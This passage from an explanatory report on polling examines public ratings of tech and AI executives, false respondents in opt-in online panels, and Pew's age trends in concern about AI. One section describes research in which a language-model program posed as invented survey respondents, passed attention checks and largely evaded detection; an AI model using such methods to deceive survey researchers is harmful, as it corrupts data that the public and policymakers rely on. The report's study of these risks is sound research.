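| Pew Research Center | 27 Jan–2 Feb | 5,086 adults | 25% | 2% | 67% | 6% | −42 |
| YouGov | 2–4 Feb | 1,604 adult citizens | 31% | 7% | 56% | 13% | −25 |
| Napolitan News Service | 10–11 Feb | 1,000 registered voters | 36% | 9% | 52% | 13% | −16 |
| Public Policy Polling | 3–4 June | 541 registered voters | 15% | 3% | 74% | 13% | −59 |
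| Morning Consult for Tech Oversight Project | 17–19 Dec | 1,800 registered voters | 33% | 10% | 49% | 18% | −16 |

The "favourable" column includes people who answered "very favourable". Adding Morning Consult's rounded percentages gives 34% for this column, but the underlying counts give 33%.

The answer options explain some of the gap between Pew's and YouGov's ratings of Zuckerberg. Pew let people say they had never heard of him, while YouGov offered a broader "don't know". About 8% of Pew's respondents gave no rating, including those who skipped the question, compared with 13% of YouGov's. That five-point difference could account for at most five of the 11 points between Pew's 67% unfavourable and YouGov's 56%. It can't explain why YouGov's favourable share was six points higher, because a broader "don't know" option can only take people away from the other answers.

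The same two polls differed less over Musk. Pew found that 42% viewed him favourably and 54% unfavourably, while YouGov found 43% and 49%. YouGov's "don't know" option could explain the whole gap in unfavourable ratings.

How the pollsters found their respondents may matter more. In the three online polls that didn't use a probability panel, 7% to 10% viewed Zuckerberg very favourably, compared with 2% or 3% in Pew's and Public Policy Polling's surveys. The pattern is similar for Musk, whom 11% viewed very favourably in Pew's survey, 19% in YouGov's and 22% in RMG's, all taken within about two weeks. Either people who join online panels like technology executives more, or some of them click on "very favorable", usually the first answer in the list, without much thought.

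The widest gap is between the two polls for the Tech Oversight Project, in which Zuckerberg's unfavourable rating was 74% in June and 49% in December. The sponsor's views can't explain the difference, since both polls had the same sponsor. Differences between the samples can't explain much of it either, at least on the traits the pollsters reported. Both polls surveyed registered voters who had divided almost evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and about 40% of each sample had at least a bachelor's degree. "No opinion" was five points higher in December, which leaves 20 of the 25 points unexplained.

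Wording and question order probably don't explain the difference between the polls either. Both pollsters called him "Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg". Public Policy Polling began its survey with him, after a short introduction about "executives of big tech companies". Morning Consult first asked whether people agreed with seven statements about AI, five of which described harms such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. If those statements had any effect, they should have made respondents less favourable to Zuckerberg, but Morning Consult's results were much less negative.

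Did Zuckerberg's reputation recover between June and December? Three comparisons suggest that any recovery was small beside the difference between pollsters:

- Public Policy Polling had asked the same question in March 2024, for Tech Oversight Project (2024), and found 17% favourable and 65% unfavourable. The unfavourable share then rose by nine points in 15 months, so dates do matter, but the favourable share was already about half of what the online polls found.
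- In June 2025, Public Policy Polling had Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, at 22% favourable and 67% unfavourable. Later the same month, YouGov's *Favorability of Public Figures* (2025) had Bezos at 27% and 54%. Over a few weeks, the change of pollster was worth 13 points on the unfavourable side, although up to seven of them could be due to a larger "don't know" share.
- Altman's unfavourable rating also fell steeply between the two polls for the Tech Oversight Project, from 50% to 30%, and the favourable rating rose from 14% to 26%. It would be a coincidence if two executives with different companies and different news coverage had both recovered so much at once.

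Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between people who answer political text messages or landline calls and people who take online surveys for a reward. The first group may follow the news more closely and hold stronger opinions, which weighting by age, education and vote wouldn't correct for. Pew's 25% to 67% is the most credible single estimate of Zuckerberg's standing in early 2025, because Pew recruited people at random and had by far the largest sample. The other polls fall on both sides of it.

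The sponsor did influence how the June results reached the public. Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced that holding these companies accountable "continues to be a political winner" and that 74% of Americans "disapprove" of Zuckerberg. The poll had asked registered voters whether their opinion of him was favourable, not whether they approved of him. The release also said that Americans did not trust the executives to make policy, but the poll had asked whom voters trusted *most* on technology policy. On that question, 7% chose the executives, 24% the federal government and 28% state governments, while 41% weren't sure.

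Trends are most reliable when the pollster stays the same. Fortune (2016) reported that 48% of registered voters viewed Zuckerberg favourably in a Morning Consult poll that February. Morning Consult's figure for December 2025 was 33%, a fall of about 15 points in ten years. Using Public Policy Polling's 15% as the end point would more than double the fall. Bezos's net rating also differed widely between pollsters in the summer of 2020, when Fortune (2020) reported +29 and Accountable Tech reported −11.

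### Executives, their companies and "AI leaders"

Some pollsters avoid the problem of unknown names by not naming anyone. On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans to rate how trustworthy "the leaders of major AI companies" are "in general" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026). Respondents can answer without having heard of Amodei, but they have to decide whom to picture, and many will think of whoever is most famous or most recently in the news. The question is also broader than CNBC's, because "in general" covers honesty about money or politics as well as conduct on AI.

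Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) instead asked whether people agreed that AI companies' "leaders are generally credible and trustworthy". Schuman and Presser found that people agree with a statement more readily than they choose the same view from two alternatives. The agreement wording would therefore probably produce higher reported trust, and it would be a mistake to treat results from the two formats as a trend.

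People can also accept a message from a speaker they dislike. In June 2026, YouGov polled people on five statements about AI, adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and by leaders and critics of the industry, without telling them who had made the remarks. According to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 65% agreed with a statement from Pichai and 54% with one from Altman. Two months later, about a quarter of young adults trusted Pichai on AI and fewer than a third trusted Altman. The samples differ in age, and people can easily agree with a well-chosen sentence, but low trust in executives evidently doesn't mean that the public rejects everything they say.

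A company's reputation can also differ from its chief executive's. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of highly visible companies, Axios (2026) reported Anthropic in 15th place and OpenAI in 68th. Three months later, young adults trusted Amodei less than Altman, by seven points. Anthropic may have benefited from similar ratings across parties, as its scores from Republicans and Democrats were one point apart, while OpenAI's were 12 points apart. Recognition probably matters more. If only people who know a company rate it, as is usual in reputation research, being little known doesn't lower its score, but it can greatly lower a person's rating when respondents have to choose an answer even if they don't know the person.

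Far fewer people have heard of Anthropic than of OpenAI. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,187 registered voters, conducted with YouGov in March for Caltech. Respondents were given a list and ticked the companies they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for the Chinese company DeepSeek and 15% for xAI, Musk's AI company. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had not gone beyond high school. People who rate Anthropic from personal knowledge are therefore disproportionately Democratic and highly educated.

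Comparing these figures with Verasight's results suggests that some people overstate what they know. In March, 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. In April, 50% of all adults did not say they were unfamiliar with Amodei, who is surely less famous than the company. Similarly, 54% had heard of Nvidia and 55% appeared to know Huang. The surveys covered different populations a month apart, and news about Anthropic may have reached more people in between. Even so, the true share of adults who could say who Amodei is must be well under half, and some of the people who chose "neither" had probably never heard of him. By contrast, almost everyone knows of Musk, but few people know of xAI.

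Young voters were more likely than older ones to have heard of the newer AI companies. The gap between voters aged 18 to 30 and those 65 and over was 13 points for OpenAI and 29 points for DeepSeek. If young adults are also more likely to have heard of the executives, fewer of CNBC's respondents were guessing than Verasight's figures for all adults imply, and more of the 76% distrust of Amodei reflects real opinion.

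Alvarez and colleagues also put an invented company, Moros, on the list. Only 1.8% of respondents claimed to have heard of it, which the researchers took as a sign of good data. But voters aged 18 to 30 were about three points more likely than the oldest group to claim to know Moros, and eight to 14 points less likely to tick the five biggest technology companies. Some of them probably clicked through the list without reading it, since it is hard to believe that so many young Americans have never heard of Google or Apple.

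## False answers in online polls of adults under 30

Some people click through online surveys without reading them, and in December 2023 they helped produce a false result that made international news. Between 2 and 5 December, YouGov surveyed 1,500 adult US citizens for the British magazine The Economist and asked whether they agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Among respondents aged 18 to 29, 8% strongly agreed and 12% tended to agree. The Economist reported the combined 20% under the headline *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth*.

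### YouGov's 20% and Pew's 3%

Only 208 of YouGov's respondents were under 30, and 207 of them answered the Holocaust question. With a sample that small, the 20% agreement figure has a margin of error of at least 5.4 points. Chance could have produced it if the true figure were 15%, but not if it were 3%. Another 30% of the group neither agreed nor disagreed, and 51% disagreed. Agreement was 8% among people aged 30 to 44, 2% among those aged 45 to 64 and 0% among those 65 and over.

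Researchers at Pew had reason to doubt the Holocaust result, because 48% of the same young respondents opposed legal abortion, about 20 points more than other pollsters had found. According to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, the researchers asked 5,140 adults on Pew's probability panel five of YouGov's questions between 16 and 21 January 2024. Both surveys were online and used the same wording and format. In Pew's survey, 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same share as in every other age group, and 23% opposed legal abortion.

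Pew added that it would not have worded the Holocaust question this way. People who are unsure tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, "myth" is ambiguous, and some respondents may answer such a sensitive question to make a point. But both surveys had these faults, so the faults can't explain the gap between 20% and 3%. The repeat survey still found some difference by age, with young adults less likely than older ones to say that Israel has the right to exist.

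YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, accepted much of the criticism. In Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), he said YouGov had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get a large enough sample, and should have excluded about half of that group. YouGov then tightened its rules. The Economist added an editor's note to its article but left the text unchanged.

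### Why false respondents claim to be young

Most bogus respondents seem to want the reward. Undark reported that YouGov paid 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and gave a $15 gift card for 25,000 points, or 30 to 60 cents a survey. At that rate, people can earn more by answering faster or opening several accounts. Some aren't in the United States. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman described an international trade in survey-taking, including Facebook posts where people buy and sell worker accounts. Other bogus respondents, especially teenagers, give absurd answers for fun.

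In a 2020 study, Pew classed 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls as bogus, compared with 1% in polls that recruited people at random. Bogus respondents disproportionately say that they are under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because they expect those answers to get them past the screening questions. If 5% of a sample of 1,500 were bogus and all 75 of those people claimed to be under 30, they would make up 36% of an under-30 group of 208.

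Pew tested for false answers in February 2022 by asking opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Among people 65 and over, 1% said yes, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*. In another study, Pew asked 16 yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects such as high blood pressure and workers' compensation. Young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were much more likely than others to answer yes to ten or more, which almost nobody could do truthfully.

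YouGov had a similar failure in Britain soon after the Holocaust poll. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018. The share of people aged 18 to 34 who were churchgoing Christians appeared to have more than tripled. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples, that share fell from 8% to 6% over the same years. YouGov checked its data when the result first attracted attention and found nothing wrong. In 2026 it apologised, and the Bible Society retracted the study.

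YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* attributed the error partly to fraudulent respondents whom the company missed because it had not applied its checks properly. It also explained that such respondents distort results most in hard-to-reach groups, because few genuine members are available and fraudsters claim to belong to these groups in the hope of getting more surveys and rewards. Young adults are one such group, so a pollster that surveys only young adults needs especially good checks.

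### What false answers do to a percentage

Suppose that a share *b* of a sample answers at random between two options. Half of them will pick each option, so the result will be:

measured share = (1 − b) × true share + b × 50%

The table shows the measured share for different values of *b*.

| True share | 5% answer at random | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
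| 20% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| 97% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 85.3% | 73.5% |

Random answers pull every result towards 50%. They make a rare opinion look several times as common as it is, and a nearly universal one look less common. In the August 2026 poll of trust in nine executives, random answers would have made distrust look lower than it was. If 10% of respondents had answered at random, true distrust would be 84% instead of 81% for Karp, or (81 − 5)/0.9, and 67% instead of 65% for Nadella. Random answers also shrink the gaps between executives without changing their order, since they add the same amount to everyone's rating.

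If some respondents always say yes, the effect on a poll depends on how the pollster words the question. Suppose 10% of respondents always choose the positive answer and true distrust of an executive is 80%. If the pollster offers a choice between "trust" and "don't trust", the poll will show 72% distrust. If the pollster instead asks whether people agree that the executive is untrustworthy, it will show 82%.

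Both patterns are special cases of one formula, in which *r* is the share of false respondents who choose the answer in question:

measured share = (1 − b) × true share + b × r

On Pew's submarine question, 12% of the supposed under-30s said yes. If the true share was zero, that 12% equals the share of false respondents in the group multiplied by the proportion of them who said yes. False respondents therefore made up 12% of the group if they all said yes, and 24% if they chose yes or no at random.

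The formula also gives a rough check on Rivers's estimate that half of YouGov's young respondents should have been excluded. That half would have had to agree with the Holocaust statement 37% of the time to turn Pew's 3% into YouGov's 20%. This is close to the 40% expected from people who choose at random among five answers, two of which are forms of agreement. The abortion result fits less well, because the same people would have had to choose an anti-abortion answer 73% of the time to turn 23% into 48%. Either more than half of the respondents should have been excluded, or some of that group did not answer at random.

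False answers could have created the majority distrust of the nine executives only if they were both very common and very one-sided. Even if every false respondent chose "don't trust", they would need to make up 30% of the sample to turn an even split on Nadella into 65% distrust, and 62% to turn an even split on Karp into the level of distrust the poll found for him. The Holocaust poll shows that a badly checked sample can contain that many false respondents, but people who click carelessly or habitually say yes would not all choose "don't trust".

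Comparisons between age groups are more vulnerable to false answers. Suppose that 80% of both young and old adults distrust an executive, but that 20% of respondents counted as young and 1% of those counted as old answer at random. Measured distrust will be 74% among the young and almost 80% among the old, even though the two groups have the same opinion. False answers can also distort trends. If the pollster then improves its checks and cuts the share of random answers in the young group to 5%, measured distrust in that group will rise from 74% to 78.5% although nobody has changed their mind.

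### Surveys answered by AI

Since late 2025, researchers have argued about whether AI is making the problem much worse. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to build a program that could complete surveys as a consistent invented person. It passed standard attention checks 99.8% of the time in 6,000 trials, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election, as Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reported.

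The number is so small because those polls were close. Turning an even split on Nadella into 65% distrust would have taken more than 300 fake respondents among the 1,088 in the August poll, all giving the same answer. Someone who wanted to change the result could still do that, but people who use AI programs to fill in surveys for the reward have no reason to favor one answer.

Westwood's critics distinguish between what such a program can do and how often anyone uses one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) point out that finishing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity for months on a panel that tracks its members' devices and past answers. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, which prevents others from checking the results. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors,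 Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise the company.

Gordon also led a study, funded by Prolific, that looked for AI-written text in survey responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a human. The figure was about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood noted Prolific's financial interest and objected that outsiders can't test its detection tool. Gordon and colleagues had made much the same complaint about Westwood's code.

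The best independent estimate is higher. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compares respondents from seven online sources with people watched in person, using the same AI-detection tests. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed, compared with 6% at Prolific, 20% at Qualtrics and 41% at Mechanical Turk. A failure doesn't prove that AI answered, because people at home may paste in text or look things up. But the tests may also miss people who use a chatbot to help with their own answers.

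Verasight, whose April poll found that half of adults didn't know Amodei, was among the seven. Nine of its 105 respondents (8.6%) failed, with a margin of error of about five points. If the same share of the April sample had chosen at random among the six possible answers, the true figures for Amodei would be only slightly different, at about 53% unfamiliar, 10.5% favourable and 11.4% unfavourable instead of 50%, 12.5% and 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not test YouGov, Generation Lab or Morning Consult.

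Pollsters have mostly responded by checking who is answering, which is probably wise because it is getting harder to tell from the answers alone whether a respondent is genuine. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detection did little better than chance when an AI agent completed a whole survey in character. Verasight reports in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that it requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares personal details with public records such as the voter file, checks respondents' locations and limits how many surveys each person can take. YouGov says it now verifies identities, looks for duplicate accounts and tracks each panelist's behaviour over time, and that under 1% of its British panelists fail its tests. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the Bible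 Society survey shows that checks work only if staff apply them properly.

### Which pollsters recruit at random

Recruiting panel members at random by post protects against fraud because nobody can join without an invitation. Courtney Kennedy, a researcher at Pew, told Undark that keeping out bad actors is now the main advantage of probability-based polling, ahead of knowing each person's chance of being selected. The table classifies four pollsters by how they say they recruit.

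| Pollster | How people come to be surveyed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Pew draws home addresses at random and recruits by post | Probability panel |
| Verasight | Random addresses, random text messages and targeted online recruitment | Mixed |
| YouGov's *Increasing numbers of Americans say antisemitism is a serious problem* | People volunteer for the panel, and YouGov selects members to match the population | Opt-in |
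| CNBC and Generation Lab | People aged 13 to 34 respond to online recruitment in randomly chosen areas | Opt-in |

Gallup also recruits its standing panel at random. The Harvard Youth Poll, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 29, has traditionally used a randomly recruited panel run by the research company Ipsos. Morning Consult uses opt-in online panels.

Most of the evidence that young adults have grown warier of AI while using it heavily has the advantage of coming from probability panels, chiefly Pew's and Gallup's. Pew's 2025 ratings of Musk and Zuckerberg share that advantage. The August ratings of nine executives and YouGov's polls on AI leaders come from opt-in panels. Verasight's ratings fall between the two types.

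Generation Lab keeps its sign-up page private and changes the address to try to stop people from sharing the link. But the panel is only for people aged 13 to 34, so an older person who wants the money has to lie about their age to join.

### The case for opt-in polls

Opt-in polls are so common partly because they cost less. Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist at Duke University and one of Westwood's critics, told Undark that a short opt-in survey can cost as little as $1 per response, while a high-quality random one can cost 50 to 500 times as much. Without the cheaper surveys, pollsters would not ask many questions about AI executives.

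Rivers defends opt-in polls by arguing that random samples are no longer very random. When only two people in 100 respond, the pollster has to assume that those two resemble the other 98, and opt-in pollsters make much the same assumption about their volunteers. Pew's cumulative response rate of about 3% gives this argument some force. Rivers also noted that pollsters underestimated support for Trump in 2016 and 2020 because they heard from too few of his voters.

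Good opt-in pollsters have done well in elections. In 2024, YouGov ranked highly on FiveThirtyEight, a website that rated pollsters on accuracy and openness. Pew accepts that opt-in polls can predict votes about as well as traditional ones. But standards vary. Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford, said the 2016 election polls that sent people straight from a website advertisement to a survey were "horribly inaccurate".

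A pollster's good record in elections is weak evidence that its polls measure rare opinions accurately. Most national elections are close to 50–50, where random answers distort results least. If a candidate has 52% support and a tenth of the sample answers at random, the poll will show 51.8%, an error too small to notice. If only 3% of people hold an opinion, the same share of random answers will raise the result to 7.7%. Gary Langer, a pollster who uses only probability samples, complained to Undark that election polls get most of the attention but are a tiny part of survey research.

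The Holocaust poll doesn't discredit all opt-in polls either. An article on the political science site Good Authority argued that the effect of a pollster's methods varies by subgroup and topic. The August poll covered only young adults, a group in which false respondents are especially common. But distrust appears to be the majority view in that group, so random answers would have made it look less common than it was. Pew's random sample also offers some reassurance, because its ratings of Musk and Zuckerberg among under-30s were close to the August results. There is no comparable check for the other seven executives.

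## Pew's yearly question on concern and excitement, by age

Pew Research Center has asked its panel about concern and excitement over AI six times since November 2021. Among adults under 30, the share who feel more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%, while the share who feel more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Pew has hardly changed the wording, so the answers are largely comparable across surveys.

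### The question and the results by age

Pew asks, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ..." and offers three answers, "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) switches the order of the first two for some respondents but always lists the third last. It has no "don't know" option. Telephone interviewers accept that answer if someone volunteers it, and people online can skip the question, but only about 1% of respondents do either.

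The age figures below come from McClain and Park. The dates and the totals for all adults come from the June topline by Pew Research Center (2026).

**More concerned than excited (%)**

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | Gap between 65+ and 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 12 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 16 |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 19 |
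| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 20 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 9 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 4 |

**More excited than concerned (%)**

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 18 |
| Dec 2022 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Aug 2024 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
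| Jun 2025 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Jun 2026 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

Among adults under 30, concern exceeded excitement by six points in 2021 and by 44 points in June 2026. Concern rose 24 points over that period, while excitement fell 14 points. The share of remaining young adults, nearly all of whom chose "equally", fell from 44% to 34%. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in any direction.

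### Older adults' concern rose first

Concern rose 13 to 16 points in every age group between December 2022 and August 2023, the shortest interval in the series. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so many people first encountered a modern chatbot during those months. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reported that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose seven points, to 33%.

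Greater awareness doesn't explain the rise by itself. In August 2023, 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little. If people had simply moved from the second group to the first, and each group had kept its opinions, overall concern would have fallen. Instead, concern rose in both groups, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little.

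Young adults' later answers fit the awareness explanation even less well. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of under-30s who had heard a lot about AI rose from about a third in 2022 to 62% in 2025. Their concern rose from 29% to 47% over the same period.

In the three years after August 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by three points among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 12 points, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64 and by two points among those 65 and over. The figure for all adults stayed between 50% and 52% throughout.

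Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%. The share who chose neither "more excited" nor "more concerned", almost all of whom answered "equally", grew from 34% to 45%. Pew hasn't reported a reason. Growing familiarity with AI may explain the shift, though chatbot use also rose among adults under 30, who became more concerned.

Concern rose faster among people 65 and over than among under-30s until 2023, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 19. The gap was 20 points in 2024, and then young adults caught up. In June 2026 it was four points, less than its margin of error of about six points, so the two groups are effectively tied. Under-30s are now eight points more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, after being 17 points less concerned in 2023.

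### Is the latest rise larger than sampling error?

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% between June 2025 and June 2026. Pew Research Center interviewed 761 people in this age group in 2025, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The 2026 survey had 569, with a margin of 4.7 points, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Both margins allow for weighting. The margin on the change is therefore:

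√(4.2² + 4.7²) = 6.3 points

The eight-point rise exceeds that. Rounding could have turned a seven-point rise into eight, but seven points would also exceed it. The 95% range for the true change runs from about two to 14 points, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

| Age | Respondents, 2025 and 2026 | Concern, 2025 and 2026 | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
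| 18–29 | 761; 569 | 47%; 55% | +8 | 6.3 |
| 30–49 | 1,785; 1,256 | 48%; 51% | +3 | 4.0 |
| 50–64 | 1,261; 902 | 52%; 47% | −5 | 4.7 |
| 65+ | 1,196; 756 | 56%; 59% | +3 | 5.0 |

The fall among people aged 50 to 64 exceeds its margin of error by so little that rounding alone could account for the excess. Their 12-point fall since 2023 is much more certain, because its margin of error would be about five points even if the group's 2023 margin was as wide as its 2026 one.

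One reason for caution is that the rise among under-30s stands out because it is the largest change among four age groups. If opinion had not changed at all, a difference that large would appear in a single group about 1.3% of the time, but in at least one of the four about 5% of the time. Taken alone, the latest rise is therefore fairly strong but not overwhelming evidence that opinion changed.

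The 2024 results make the evidence of rising concern among under-30s much stronger. Their concern was 39% in August 2024, so it rose by 16 points in two years. If the 2024 margin of error was as wide as the one in 2026, the margin on the two-year change would be 6.6 points. Pew draws every sample from the same panel, so some people probably answered in more than one year, which usually makes the measured change more precise than this calculation suggests.

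The latest fall in young adults' excitement, from 14% to 11%, is within sampling error. The fall from 25% since 2021 is not.

### Age, cohort and period effects

Three kinds of effect could lie behind a trend like this one:

- An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. People looking for a first job may worry about AI more than people close to retirement, whatever year they were born in.
- A cohort effect comes from being born in certain years. People who had chatbots at school might keep a distinctive attitude to AI for life.
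- A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at once, such as the release of ChatGPT.

Pollsters can't fully separate these effects because the year of a survey always equals a respondent's year of birth plus their age (give or take a birthday). Suppose that concern depends on all three in a simple way:

concern = *a* × age + *c* × birth year + *p* × survey year

Adding any number to both *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, leaves every prediction unchanged.

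For example, if concern rose by five points a year at every age, the cause could be a period effect of five points a year. It could also be an age effect of five points for each year of life combined with a cohort effect of five points for each later year of birth. In the second case, people who were 25 in 2025 become five points more concerned as they turn 26, and the new 25-year-olds are five points more concerned than the previous ones were because they were born a year later. Both explanations predict the same answers from everyone in every year, so a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers have to make an assumption from outside the data, such as that growing older has no effect of its own.

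People who were 18 to 29 in November 2021 were about 22 to 34 in June 2026, so they now fall into two of Pew's published age groups, which makes their views harder to track. In those two groups, 55% and 51% are more concerned than excited. If concern varies little within each group, a little over half of the people who were young adults in 2021 are now more concerned than excited, up from 31%. That would mean many of them changed their minds.

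Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose instead that nobody changed their mind, and that concern rose only because new people entered the 18-to-29 group as others turned 30. About five twelfths of the 2026 group were too young to be in the 2021 group. If the other seven twelfths had stayed at 31%, the share of newcomers who were concerned would have to be:

(55 − 31 × 7/12)/(5/12) = 89%

Five twelfths slightly overstates the share of newcomers, since only 4.64 years passed between the surveys. With the exact interval, 93% of newcomers would have had to be concerned if the others had stayed at 31%. No age group has exceeded 61% in any of the six surveys. Even if 65% of newcomers were concerned, concern among the others would have had to rise from 31% to 48%.

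Replacement explains the latest year's change even less well. Only about a twelfth of the group was new, so replacement could have added at most 8.3 points. It would have added that much only if everyone who turned 18 was more concerned than excited and no one who turned 30 was.

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 also fell mostly because people changed their minds. The group spans 15 years of age, and nearly three years' worth of people aged in and out between August 2023 and June 2026. If those who joined had kept the 48% concern of the younger group they came from, and those who left had matched the 59% of the group they were leaving, this turnover alone would have lowered concern by only about two points.

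The changes probably have more than one cause. The jump in 2023 looks like a period effect, since every age group moved together within eight months. The rise since 2024 does not fit a uniform period effect, because it was largely confined to adults under 30. Something may have happened that matters more to people who are studying or starting work, or people born around the turn of the century may have formed a lasting attitude. Both explanations fit the figures so far. If today's young adults stay unusually wary after 30 and the next group of 18-year-olds does not share their wariness, a cohort effect will look more likely. An age effect will look more likely if today's young adults become less wary and the new 18-year-olds are as wary as they were.

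### What "more concerned than excited" covers

Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, not to rate the strength of either. The rise to 55% therefore means that more young adults lean towards concern, but not necessarily that their concern is more intense. The "don't trust" answer in the August poll of executives doesn't show strength of feeling either.

The middle answer, which about a third of under-30s chose in 2026, is also ambiguous. People can be "equally concerned and excited" because they feel both strongly or because they feel little of either. In June 2025, 38% of adults gave this answer, but Kennedy and colleagues reported that only 15% in the same survey rated both the risks and the benefits of AI for society as high. Many people who chose the middle answer are therefore probably moderately concerned and moderately excited. Without that option,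 more people would almost certainly have answered "concerned."

Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI in "daily life," which is narrower than AI as a whole. In that 2025 survey, 74% of adults thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66% said the same about developing medicines. Nearly three quarters were willing to let AI help with their own day-to-day tasks at least a little. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. So a concerned person may welcome many uses of AI while objecting to others.

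The answers also don't show what people are concerned about. When Pew asked concerned people for their reasons in 2021, they mentioned lost jobs, surveillance and hacking, and a lack of human connection, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). In 2025, Pew instead asked people why they rated AI's risks to society as high. The most common reason, which 27% gave, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. Because the questions differed, the answers can't show whether people's reasons have changed.

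Young adults worry more than older people about what AI will do to human abilities. In 2025, 61% of under-30s thought it would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of people 65 and over. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 58% and 40%. In June 2026, 49% of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help (Kikuchi et al.). A large majority of young adults also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

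People's fears for society don't always match their own experience. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of under-30s said chatbots hurt their own creativity, while 25% said chatbots helped it. Among the two-thirds who use chatbots, about three in ten reported harm to their own creativity, half the share who expected other people's creativity to suffer.

The meaning of "AI" has changed too. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped that explanation in 2022. Concern hardly moved that year, so the new wording probably made little difference, unless a real change in opinion cancelled it out. Technology policy analyst Daniel Castro raised a more serious problem, arguing to TechNewsWorld that people who answered in 2021 "were thinking about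 very different technologies". Someone who was excited about speech recognition then and is concerned about chatbots now may not have changed their mind about anything. The trend is still real, but it reflects changes in what people think of as AI as well as changes in how they feel about it.

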